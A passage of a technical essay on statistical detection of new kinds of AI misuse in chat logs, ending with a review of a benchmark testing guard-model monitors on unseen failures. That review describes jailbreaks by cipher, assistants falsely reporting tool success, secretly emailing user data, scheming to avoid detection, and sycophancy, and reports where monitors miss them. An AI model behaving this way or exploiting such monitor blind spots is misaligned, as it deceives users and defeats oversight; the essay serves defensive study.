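A threshold on any of these scores needs a known error rate to be useful. Conformal p-values provide one without assuming that the classes are Gaussian. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the known cases in two. One part builds a score $s$, with lower values for more unusual cases, and the other part, the calibration set of $n$ cases, shows what scores known cases normally get. The p-value of a new case $x$ is its rank among them:

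$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s(X_i)\le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If the calibration set has 999 conversations and four of them score no higher than the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005.

A case from the same distribution as the calibration set is guaranteed to have at most a 1% chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less, and likewise for any other cutoff. This is because random draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely, so the new case is equally likely to have any rank. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but cases from the new class may then get ordinary p-values. No level of recall is guaranteed.

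Conversations from January and June are not exchangeable if people's use of the system changed in between. Even a change in class shares can break the guarantee. For example, if fraud tends to get lower scores than harmless chat and its share doubles, more than 1% of known cases will fall below the 1% cutoff.

One remedy is to calibrate each known class separately and flag a case only if its p-value is low for every class. A fraud case is then flagged at most 1% of the time, however common fraud has become, as long as fraud still looks the same, which open-set label shift also assumes. A flagged case has an empty prediction set, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat as a sign of unfamiliarity.

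The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and a company usually has only one. With 999 calibration cases and a cutoff of 0.01, the actual false positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points across sets. The earlier lower bound on the unseen share would have failed if the false positive rate had been 1.06% instead of 1%. Reducing the standard deviation to half of that difference, 0.03 percentage points, would take about 110,000 calibration conversations. Bates and colleagues also give stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

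### Many conversations at once

When there are many conversations to screen, reviewers may care more about the false discovery rate (the expected fraction of flagged cases that are false alarms) than about the false positive rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a level $q$ that the reviewers choose. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest is at most $qk/m$, and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure also controls the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets.

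The requirement is hard to meet when misuse is rare. To flag 60 of 100,000 conversations with a false discovery rate of 10%, each must have a p-value of at most 0.1 × 60/100,000, or 0.00006. A p-value that small needs a calibration set of at least about 17,000 conversations. Each flagged conversation would also have to be stranger than about 99.994% of known ones.

Conformal p-values can also test whether a batch contains anything new, which was difficult with the likelihood ratio. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, adds up their logarithms. But all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If its cases happen to look more ordinary than usual, every p-value tends to be too small, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates.

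Bates and colleagues show that a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set. Adjusting the critical value fixes this, and the test needs no model of the new class. However, it would also raise an alarm if the known classes had changed.

### Counting types seen only once

Conformal p-values can help decide whether a case is unusual, but not how much misuse is still unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good on the frequencies of species, uses only the labels of past cases. If $M_1$ types appear exactly once among $n$ cases, the estimated probability that the next case is of a new type is

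$$\frac{M_1}{n}$$

Suppose a company has labelled 1,000 incidents, and 30 types of misuse appear exactly once. The estimate is 30/1,000, so the next incident has about a 3% chance of being a type the company hasn't recorded. If one of the 1,000 incidents is set aside at random, there is a 3% chance that its type is absent from the other 999. If the incidents are exchangeable, the chance that the next incident's type is absent from all 1,000 is nearly the same.

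This 3% is a share of incidents, not conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to a recorded incident, about three in 100,000 would lead to one of a new type. The 3% also covers all unrecorded types together, and does not show how many there are or what they look like. It depends on how finely reviewers divide incidents into types, because merging romance fraud with invoice fraud could turn two singletons into one type seen twice. It also leaves out misuse that reviewers would never recognise as an incident.

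"New" also has a narrower meaning here than in the mixture setting. Under exchangeability, every type was already possible at a fixed rate, and a new type is one that hadn't appeared yet. A kind of misuse that became possible only last month, when the system gained a new tool, violates this assumption.

### From a count to a test

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) turns the estimate into a test of whether a particular case has a new label. The basic p-value is $(M_1+1)/(n+1)$, which is 31/1,001, or 3.1%, in the example. A small p-value is evidence that the label is *not* new. The guarantee limits the probability that a case has a new label and the test rules that out.

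At a 5% level, the test would rule out a new type for every incident, regardless of its details. This is valid because only about 3% of incidents are of a new type, but it makes the test useless for finding those incidents.

A second version also uses the features of each case. It trains a score on types seen at least twice, with higher values for cases that resemble them, and compares the new case with the singletons:

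$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{singletons that score at least as high as the new case}\}}{n+1}$$

The p-value is 1/1,001 for an incident that resembles the common types more than all 30 singletons do, and it rises back to 3.1% for an incident that resembles them less than all 30 do. At a 1% level, the test therefore rules out a new type when at most nine singletons resemble the common types at least as much as the incident does.

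Xie and colleagues use this test to build prediction sets. Each set lists the plausible known labels and, unless the test rules out unseen labels, a "joker" that stands for all of them. Under exchangeability, the set contains the right answer at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, where $\alpha$ is a fixed error allowance divided in advance between the tests and the classification. Ordinary conformal sets contain only labels from the data, so they can't achieve this when new labels are common. If half of the next cases have new labels, ordinary sets are right at most half of the time.

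The first experiments used simulated data with infinitely many possible labels, 2,000 labelled cases and a target of 90%. Standard conformal sets fell further below the target as new labels became more common, while Xie and colleagues' adjusted method stayed close to the target throughout. But when new labels were rarest, at about 0.6% of cases, the adjusted method always left out the joker and so missed every new label. It still met the target because so few cases had new labels.

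A separate test can declare a case new by returning the joker alone. In these simulations, the method's automatic tuning never gave that test any of the error allowance, so the joker could appear only alongside known classes, which marks a case as possibly new.

The other experiments used photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images and a target of 80%. The method reached the target at every sample size, and it included the joker less often as more faces became known. Standard sets missed the target when the sample was small. Images whose label appeared only once were used for training and not for calibration, which made the sets much smaller and explains part of the method's success. The best-performing version adjusts its error allowance to the data, and Xie and colleagues have no finite-sample proof for it. They leave extending the method to changing distributions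 for future work.

### Why no detector works for every unseen class

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that if the known and unseen classes may overlap, a detector trained only on known cases can't approach the lowest possible error for every possible unseen class as its training data grow.

In the photograph example, one fifth of harmless chats have two photographs. If stalking requests never have two, the best rule accepts a chat with two, but if stalking requests are common and nearly always have two, the best rule flags it. The training data are the same in both situations, so a detector can't learn from them which rule to use.

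Ruling out overlap between the known and unseen classes isn't enough to make detection learnable either. Fang and colleagues prove this for classifiers of limited complexity when the number of possible inputs is infinite. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that it remains true with no limit on complexity. Any finite training set leaves gaps, and an input in a gap might belong to a known class or to the unseen one.

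They also prove that if the unseen class has share $\alpha$, no method can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case where the classes don't overlap. For a share of 10%, this bound is 9%, while accepting everything as known gives an error of 10%.

Further restrictions make detection learnable again. Fang and colleagues show that if the known and unseen classes don't overlap and there are finitely many possible inputs, a sufficiently flexible classifier can succeed, because the training data eventually include nearly everything that the known classes produce. They also show that if the known classes have only finitely many possible distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single classifier is nearly the best both on the known cases and on every unseen distribution that might accompany them.

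Garov and Chaudhuri give three restrictions for continuous data:

- **A gap.** If every unseen case is more than a distance $\tau$ from the known region, the detector can draw a ball of radius $\tau$ around each training case and accept whatever falls inside one. It will never accept an unseen case, and it accepts more of the known cases as the data grow.
- **Smoothness.** If the classes don't overlap and the density of either the known or the unseen cases can't change too abruptly, the two groups can't be densely packed against each other. A similar detector then works with smaller balls, or one that accepts only regions where known cases are common.
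- **A convex region.** If the known cases have a density and fill a region without dents or holes, and no unseen case falls inside it, the detector can accept everything between the training cases.

When there is a gap or the densities are smooth, an analyst can fix the necessary sample size in advance only if the size of the known region is also limited. For a convex region in two or more dimensions, even that limit isn't enough.

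The number of training cases needed can also be impossibly large in many dimensions. If known cases fill a ball in 300 dimensions and $\tau$ is half its radius, covering it takes at least $2^{300}$ training cases. Real embeddings probably vary in far fewer directions, but we don't know how many of those matter for a new kind of misuse. A gap between known cases and new misuse is also doubtful, since a stalking request can differ very little from a harmless question about a holiday photograph.

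Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such favourable properties. A detector's success on one unseen class is therefore weak evidence that it will detect another.

These impossibility results apply to detectors trained only on known cases. An unlabelled batch supplies some of the missing information, because it shows where the new cases fall. This information makes Blanchard and colleagues' ranking of cases possible.

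### What each method needs and gives

| Method | Data it needs | Guarantee | Size of the unseen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence or distance threshold | Labelled known cases | None without calibration | No |
| OpenMax | Labelled known cases, and some unfamiliar ones for tuning | Limits how far known labels extend, but gives no error rate | No |
| Conformal p-values | Known cases, some held out for calibration | False positive rate, under exchangeability | Only a lower bound, and only with a batch |
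| Good–Turing estimate | Labels of past cases | Approaches the true share in large random samples | Combined share of all types not yet seen |
| Xie and colleagues' prediction sets | Labels and features of past cases | How often the set is right, under exchangeability | Same as Good–Turing |
| Fitted rejection class | Labelled known cases and a batch containing the new class | Correct shares in large samples, if its assumptions hold | Yes, with an interval for the density ratio model |

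Combining conformal p-values with Blanchard and colleagues' formula gives a lower bound on the share of new cases in a batch. If the p-value cutoff is 1% and the detector flags 3% of a large batch, at least about 2% of the batch is new, provided that the known cases are exchangeable with the calibration set. The bound requires no assumption about the shape of the unseen class, whereas the density ratio model needs one for its estimate. But the bound can be far below the true share if many new cases resemble known ones.

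Only the fitted rejection class can describe the new cases as a group. A distance score doesn't separate stalking requests from corrupted text or conversations in an unusual language, so someone still has to sort them. But it can flag the first stalking request as soon as it arrives, before there are enough similar cases to justify a new component.

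## Which of the method's assumptions fail in deployment logs?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) called anomaly detection integral to preventing novel misuses of AI and named open-set detection as one of the research areas to build on. A fitted rejection class can provide more than an anomaly score, but it requires more assumptions about the logs. Some failures of these assumptions make the estimated share of the unseen class wrong but leave the new cases in the rejection class, where a reviewer could find them. Other failures put the new cases in the known classes, where nobody will look for them.

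### A hundred stalking requests and fifty thousand video edits

Suppose a company's logs for one month contain 10 million conversations, and 100 of them are stalking requests, the new kind of misuse. Another 50,000 come from benign drift, meaning change over time in the harmless use of a system. These are about a video-editing tool the company has just added, and they resemble nothing in the training data. Suppose the mixture model puts the stalking requests and the drift conversations, 50,100 in all, into the rejection class and nothing else.

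The estimated unseen share is then 0.501%, but the true share of the stalking requests is 0.001%, so only about 0.2% of the rejection class is misuse. If the stalking requests doubled the next month, the estimate would rise to 0.502%. If video editing grew by a tenth, it would rise to 0.551%. The estimate therefore measures drift, and the company would learn almost nothing about misuse from watching it.

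The rejection class still has some value, because misuse is 200 times more common in it than in the logs as a whole. Fitting more components might also separate the stalking requests from the video edits. With embeddings of 300 numbers and components of equal width in every direction, adding a component for the stalking requests would improve the BIC if it raised the log-likelihood by an average of about 24 per request. But 50,000 conversations about video editing probably wouldn't form a single round cluster. If they split into 500 groups of 100, the stalking requests would be one component among 501, and its size wouldn't distinguish it from the others.

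### Harmless use doesn't stand still

The prompts in real chat logs change substantially over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared sets of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. The comparison used MAUVE, which scores the overlap between two collections of text in an embedding space from 0 to 1. Random samples of the prompts scored 0.96 against each other, but prompts from one month scored only 0.54 on average against prompts from earlier months. The overlap shrank as the gap in time grew.

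Groups of users who differed in when they joined or how much they wrote scored 0.61, and groups from different regions scored 0.05. The regional score may partly reflect differences in language. Seegmiller and Preum restricted the data to English, but one of their example prompts from Paris is in French.

These scores compare all prompts at once, so part of the change could be a change in class shares, which open-set label shift allows. How much of the change breaks the method's assumptions depends on how the analyst defines the classes. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used a language model to sort about 175,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by the user's purpose. Over six months of 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of conversations, text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%, and requests just to open a website fell from 5.3% to 1.7%.

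Suppose an analyst treated the early conversations as a single "harmless" class, with the user's purpose as the only feature. The smallest ratio of a purpose's later share to its early share would be at most 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. An estimator based on that ratio would put at least 68% of the later conversations in an unseen class, even though every listed purpose already appeared in the early ones. If the analyst instead made each purpose a known class, the same change would be ordinary label shift, and the estimated unseen share would be zero.

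Splitting the harmless class into finer classes therefore only partly fixes the problem. It requires labelled examples of each finer class, and it doesn't help with a use that none of them covers, such as the new video tool, or when a finer class itself changes. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods and found that the later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format.

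A company could also refresh its labelled data. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users hardly changed their habits, and that most of the change came from new users who behaved differently from the start. The company could therefore focus its labelling on new users. But their conversations may already include the new misuse, which causes a different problem, described below.

Some researchers allow known classes to change a little. *RLSbench* (2023) studies "relaxed label shift", in which class shares can change freely but each class's distribution can move by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. This tolerance limits which unseen classes anyone could detect. Suppose there is a single known class, and change is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of cases. Adding an unseen class with share $\pi$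 moves the batch away from the known class by at most $\pi$. If $\pi\le\epsilon$, a change in the known class alone could have produced the same batch. To rule this out for 100 unseen-class cases in 10 million, the company would have to know that its harmless traffic had changed by less than one part in 100,000.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested several detectors under drift, using the scene photographs described earlier. The average precision of uPU, an older method for PU learning, fell from 1.00 to 0.21 when the known classes changed. They also prove a result for a simplified model with one known class and more dimensions than cases. If the new class is rare and its distinguishing signal is much weaker than the drift, a classifier trained to separate old data from new will very probably rank cases of the new class worse than guessing would, because it learns to recognise the drift instead.

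The paper's own method, CoLOR, does well in that setting, but it assumes that the known classes stay within the range the training data cover. A new product feature or language would violate that assumption. Better embeddings also helped in the paper's tests. Features from a large network trained on images and captions reduced the effect of drift for the scene photographs, probably because they depended less on incidental details.

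### New and harmful are different properties

Sometimes the rejection class fills with harmless conversations even though no assumption has failed. The model is designed to detect any class that was absent from the training data, whether or not it is harmful. Requests to edit a video are such a class, so a model that puts them in the rejection class is working correctly, even though the company wants to find misuse.

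| | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A question about a recipe | A request to edit a video, just after the tool's launch |
| Harmful | A fake invoice | A request to find a former partner from holiday photographs |

A mixture model can help separate the two columns, but separating the rows requires a judgement about consequences, which the likelihood does not represent.

In related research on images, *ClusterMine* (2025) says an ideal OOD detector reacts to new kinds of object but not to changes in how familiar objects look, and reports that existing supervised detectors are susceptible to such changes. Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, measured this with small photographs from ten classes, five of them known. Standard scores, including softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, distinguished new classes from ordinary photographs of the known classes with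 an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00. When Oda altered the colours and lighting of the known photographs, the AUROC for distinguishing new classes from them fell to between 0.50 and 0.57, close to guessing.

A method that also had the true labels of each group of photographs, with all the new classes labelled "other", reached 0.99. Deployment logs lack those labels. Oda argues that labels computed from the same inputs can't replace them, because they add no information beyond the inputs. Judgements by human raters can replace them, and so can later outcomes, such as a complaint from a victim. A language model that reads the whole conversation might also help if the mixture model uses only an embedding, since an embedding leaves out much of the text.

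Oda's test measures whether a method can separate new kinds of object from changes in appearance. Video editing counts as new by that standard, so even if a method scored perfectly, someone would still have to decide that video editing is harmless and the stalking requests are not.

### Many small classes instead of one

The density ratio model has a single unseen class, so one set of coefficients must describe every new case. Suppose the known class is N(0,1), and the batch also contains two new groups, N(4,1) and N(−4,1), each making up 1% of it. With $x$ as the only feature, the fitted unseen class can be on one side of the known class but not on both. EM would fit one of the new groups, depending on its starting values, and leave the other in the known class. The method would then miss one kind of misuse and estimate the unseen share at about 1% instead of 2%.

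A model with several components can cover several groups. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) describes a detector that uses a small set of Gaussian bumps to compare a batch with anomaly-free data. The bumps compete with each other and can point to different unusual regions. The groups that such methods find may not match the categories an investigator would recognise, which is a harder problem.

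Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of this in *Generalized Category Discovery in Event-Centric Contexts*. They collected several thousand reports of real scams, written in Chinese and much longer than the texts in earlier benchmarks. Online shopping scams were 100 times as common as the rarest category. They treated 35% of the categories as new and labelled a tenth of the reports in each of the others. Their method, PaMA, clusters embeddings of the reports, has a language model describe the pattern in each cluster, and uses these descriptions to reassign doubtful reports.

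PaMA's accuracy on the new scam categories was 44.1%, compared with 86.0% on short questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the categories are balanced. The 44.1% is also a favorable figure, because it comes from the setting that worked best on that dataset. With the default setting, accuracy was 33.2%, below the 36.2% of the best competing method. The researchers also gave PaMA the number of categories, and every report described a scam, so it never had to find scams among harmless conversations.

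Small categories tend to get grouped with large ones. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, a victim paid 2,880 yuan for an item in a computer game and never received it. The clustering put the report with online shopping scams, and the language model later moved it to a category for games. PaMA processes large, compact clusters first, so that their patterns don't also dominate the descriptions of smaller ones, and it filters out reports that match an existing pattern. Without these two steps, accuracy on the new categories fell from 33.2% to 28.8%.

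Clusters can also reflect real patterns in the data without being useful. Embeddings may group scam reports by the sequence of events, such as a victim paying for a service online and the scammer vanishing, while the annotators grouped them by the service offered, such as a loan or a driving licence. PaMA uses labelled examples to bring its descriptions closer to the annotators' categories. But a new category has no labelled examples, and Luo and colleagues say that learning its precise criteria remains an open challenge.

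### Too rare to register

Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that the share of data from unseen classes stays fixed as the sample grows. That share was 40% in both their simulation and their phone-price data, 40,000 times the share of stalking requests in the example.

Rarity would be a problem even without drift. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% flags about 100,000 of the 10 million conversations by mistake, and this number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 315. Even if the detector also flagged all 100 stalking requests, they would add less than a third of a standard deviation. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, they would add about three. The 50,000 video edits would add over 150 standard deviations even at the 1% rate, so a test for an unseen class would almost certainly give a positive result because of the video edits, not the stalking requests.

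More traffic can make the problem worse if the number of new cases stays the same. In the simple case with normal distributions described earlier, 100 new cases among 100,000 were detectable in principle if their mean was at least about 1.5 standard deviations from the known mean. For 100 new cases among 10 million, that limit rises to about 2.6. Below the limit, EM will probably find no component for the new cases and leave them in the known classes.

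The analyst can make the class less rare by searching a smaller part of the logs. If every stalking request includes a photograph, and only 1% of conversations do, then fitting the model to only those conversations raises the share of stalking requests from 0.001% to 0.1%. But the analyst has to guess where the new misuse will appear. Searching many parts of the logs separately avoids the guess, but each search adds another chance of a false alarm.

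### One sender, thousands of conversations

The likelihood treats every conversation as an independent draw, but a few senders can dominate a log. Hicke and Tomlinson also studied WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger version of WildChat. They found that 200,698 conversations, or 6.27% of the dataset, began with the same instructions, which told the model to play a chatty character in an online game's group chat. In 39% of the conversations, the first 500 characters matched those of at least 99 others. Among the most common templates, most arrived in sudden spikes.

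A template that first appears after training is easy for a new component to fit, because its conversations lie close together and far from the known classes. The model might correctly estimate that 6% of conversations belong to unseen classes, but those conversations might all come from one program that someone wrote for a game.

Repetition also makes the results look more certain than they are. If conversations come in sets of 100 near-copies, 10 million conversations contain about as much information as 100,000 independent ones, so Liu and colleagues' confidence intervals should be about ten times as wide. Conformal p-values have the same weakness, since conversations from one sender are not exchangeable with those from others.

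An analyst can keep one copy of each template, count accounts instead of conversations, or compute intervals by resampling whole accounts. Each has drawbacks. Removing duplicates can hide misuse, because the repetition may itself be the evidence. A thousand near-identical requests for scam messages form an obvious cluster, but removing the duplicates leaves only one odd conversation. It would be better to keep the number of copies as a feature. Counting accounts is imperfect because one group can run many of them. Filtering out high-volume sources can also discard much of the data. Hicke and Tomlinson removed internet addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, including any with more than 161 conversations. This removed only 3,099 of about 1.8 million addresses, but about a fifth of the conversations.

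### When the training data already contain the new misuse

The methods learn what is known from labelled examples, and reviewers label many more conversations "harmless" than they can read with care. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the examples labelled "harmless" are really stalking requests that nobody noticed, and that stalking requests have a share $\pi$ in the new batch, with $\pi$ at least as large as $c$. With one known class and a region free of stalking requests, the smallest-ratio estimate becomes

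$$\text{estimated unseen share}=\frac{\pi-c}{1-c}$$

If one in 200,000 training examples is an unnoticed stalking request, and the rate in the batch is one in 100,000, the method's estimate of such requests' share of the batch is about half the true value. If the two rates are equal, the estimate is zero, however much data there is. The method can therefore detect misuse that has become more common since the reviewers labelled the data. If the rate hasn't changed, the method treats the misuse as part of ordinary harmless use.

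People also disagree about labels. Hicke and Tomlinson each judged whether the AI had completed the user's task in about 250 conversations, and they agreed on only 62% of them. They had deliberately included many doubtful cases, and the question is vague when someone has only typed "Hi". For the scam reports, Luo and colleagues give an average consistency of 91.8%, which still leaves disagreement on about 8% of labels, thousands of times the share of the stalking requests. Reviewers may also overlook one kind of fraud entirely when choosing examples, and it will later look like a new class.

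Trimming, as in Cappozzo and colleagues' method, can remove mislabelled examples that lie far from the rest of their class. A company could also use harmless examples from before the misuse was possible, for instance from before the chatbot could read photographs. Older examples increase the error from drift, but recent ones are more likely to contain the new misuse.

### Harm that leaves the data looking ordinary

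A traveller trying to remember where a photograph was taken and a stalker trying to find someone's home can type the same question. If the two groups' conversations have the same distribution, the known class fully accounts for the unseen one, and an estimator based on the smallest ratio puts the unseen class's share at zero. Computing different features from those conversations would not change this.

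In other cases, the information exists but the chosen features leave it out. *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) studies failures that first appear after deployment and come from a change in how a system behaves, without a shift in the distribution of its data. For example, a car's speed and brake pressure could each keep their usual range and frequency, but the speed no longer falls when the driver brakes. A detector that checks each measurement separately would miss this failure.

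Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks in which the training data contained ordinary anomalies but none of these failures. Existing detectors for sensor data did much worse on them than their published scores suggested. Those scores had often relied on two aids that are unavailable in real use: using the true labels to turn missed detections into correct ones, and setting the alarm threshold with the test data. With both aids, even untrained methods could match the trained detectors.

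Their own method, SPIE-AD, estimates a model of how the measurements affect each other and checks whether new data still fit it. It outperformed the existing detectors on all eight benchmarks and on six other datasets, without either aid. The method won't transfer directly to chat logs, because conversations don't follow physical equations. But misuse can have the same structure, as when AI agents in the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied chained familiar actions together.

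A mixture model fitted to whole sessions could find such a chain if the features recorded the order and timing of the actions. A Gaussian with an unrestricted covariance matrix can represent a change in the relationship between two features even when each feature's own distribution stays the same. But each extra feature adds parameters and another way for harmless use to drift. When the harm depends on facts outside the logs, such as whether the person in the photograph has fled from the user, the company needs another source of information, such as a complaint or a police report.

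### People who respond to the detector

The estimators treat the unseen class as a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for galaxies and honey samples, which don't change when someone classifies them, but people who misuse an AI system may change their behavior once the company starts to ban accounts based on the rejection class. They then have a reason to look like ordinary users, which would make the unseen class less separable from the known ones and therefore harder to detect.

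As the unseen class moves closer to the known ones, its estimated share falls. It would also fall if the bans had reduced misuse, and we can't tell from the estimate alone which happened. Recall measured on past cases would also be too high, because those cases date from before people adapted.

A company can keep the details of the detector private and refit it often. It can also prefer features that people can't change without giving up the misuse. Even with these measures, the assumption of a fixed distribution still fails. Reviewers could find misuse that the detector has stopped catching by reading a random sample of conversations, chosen without regard to the detector's output, as long as they can recognise the misuse. But if it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one case.

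## Do monitors trained on known failures catch unfamiliar ones?

Many companies already run monitors trained on failures they know about. If those monitors also caught new kinds of failure, a rejection class would have little left to find. Whether they do is hard to test with ready-made guard models, because their developers train them on huge safety datasets that may already include any failure a tester can think of. A tester who discovered a new one could use it only briefly, because developers would soon train against it too.

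Feng and colleagues avoided this problem in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), by training their own monitors on restricted data. Their guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, which left out seven kinds of failure:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user gets round the model's refusals, for example by writing a harmful request in a simple cipher.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant covers up a tool's failure. In one example, a request to create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready.
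- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly does something else, such as emailing the user's data to someone before checking whether 17 is prime.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant lavishly praises whatever the user believes.
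- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user towards self-defeating behaviour.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the training data already contained these failures by having a language model look for each kind in samples of the data. It flagged controlling answers in 7.8% of the guard-model conversations and every other kind in 4% or less, and they attribute most of these matches to the model's judging errors. The text used to pretrain the underlying language models probably still included insecure code and many of the other failures. The failures are new only to the safety training, but Feng and colleagues argue that this is where a guard model learns what counts as unsafe.

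Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of a familiar kind, or about 22.

### What the guard model caught

The main results are for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Feng and colleagues also added two novelty scores to it. One is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here one trained on safe conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading, from those of safe conversations. The combined score is

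$$S_{\text{combined}}(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{novelty}}(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest weight that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Choosing it this way requires no examples of the unfamiliar failures, which a company wouldn't have either.

The guard model caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, rising to 45.7% with both novelty scores, but these averages include the familiar conversations as an eighth test set. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The last column of this table comes from a training experiment discussed below.

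| Failure left out of training | Guard model | With both novelty scores | Guard model also trained on the other six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
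| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

Nearly all of the gain from the novelty scores came on the four kinds of failure that the guard model already partly caught, where average recall rose from 54% to 68%. Average recall on insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception stayed at about 1%, which is no better than random flagging for a monitor that also flags 1% of safe conversations.

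The gain also depends on how many false alarms the company can accept. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the reported average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding both raised it from 44.1% to 50.2%, and Mahalanobis distance alone brought it to 56.3%. A company with 10 million conversations a month would probably need a stricter threshold than either of these.

Another idea was to train five guard models and use the highest of their scores, in the hope that they would disagree about unfamiliar cases. This did slightly worse than a single guard model, because the five scores were highly correlated.

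### Why the novelty scores fail

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a conversation. If the language model gives token $x_t$ the probability $p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ after reading the earlier ones, the perplexity of a text with $T$ tokens is

$$\exp\left\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right\}$$

Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, so the conversation's perplexity is 2. If five of the tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, because the assistant lies about a tool call, perplexity rises only to 2.2. If half of the tokens have a probability of 0.1, because the assistant flatters the user throughout, it rises to 4.5.

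The examples that Feng and colleagues plot fit this pattern. Many tokens are surprising in a sycophantic reply, but very few are when a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, because the call itself is in the normal format. A score based on the most surprising passage might do better, though odd names and typos would also raise it.

For Mahalanobis distance, they suggest that activations can fail to separate things the model never had to distinguish in training. If the guard model never had to tell secure code from insecure code, it may represent the two almost identically. This resembles the image network that never had to distinguish cats from dogs.

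A further experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues also computed the distance using activations from the original Gemma model, before any safety training could have collapsed those distinctions. Average recall on the seven unfamiliar kinds was at most 32.7%, compared with 38.1% using the guard model's activations, and recall on insecure code was still zero. Irrelevant variation in the general-purpose activations probably outweighed any extra distinctions they preserved.

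Irrelevant dimensions can hide even a large difference. Suppose activations have 3,000 dimensions and those of safe conversations are exactly Gaussian. The squared distance of a safe conversation is then about 3,000, with a standard deviation of 77, and 1% of safe conversations exceed about 3,183. If a new failure shifts every case by ten standard deviations in one direction, it adds only 100 to the squared distance on average, so a detector with that threshold would catch only about 15% of the cases.

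A hundred such cases would be easy to see as a group, though, because they are all shifted in the same direction. The detector can't use this because it scores each conversation separately, but a mixture component fitted to a batch could. Plots of the activations of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5 32B, show a hint of such a pattern. Familiar conversations lie mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, while insecure code and tool deception lie well away from it. Even so, adding Mahalanobis distance to that guard model raised recall on insecure code only from zero to 3.2%. Feng and colleagues didn't fit a rejection class, so we don't yet know whether one would find these cases.

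### Larger models and more kinds of failure

Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with six models from two families. These are the averages over the seven unfamiliar kinds, leaving out the familiar set:

| Underlying model | Guard model | With both novelty scores | Guard model also trained on the other six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5% | 29.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0% | 31.7% | 39.6% |
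| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4% | 27.4% | 36.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

When combined with both novelty scores, the smallest Qwen model did slightly better than a guard model about 20 times its size without them. Guard models improved with size in both families, but the combined monitor got worse from Gemma 9B to Gemma 27B. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings. All six guard models, regardless of size, caught 0.0% of the insecure code.

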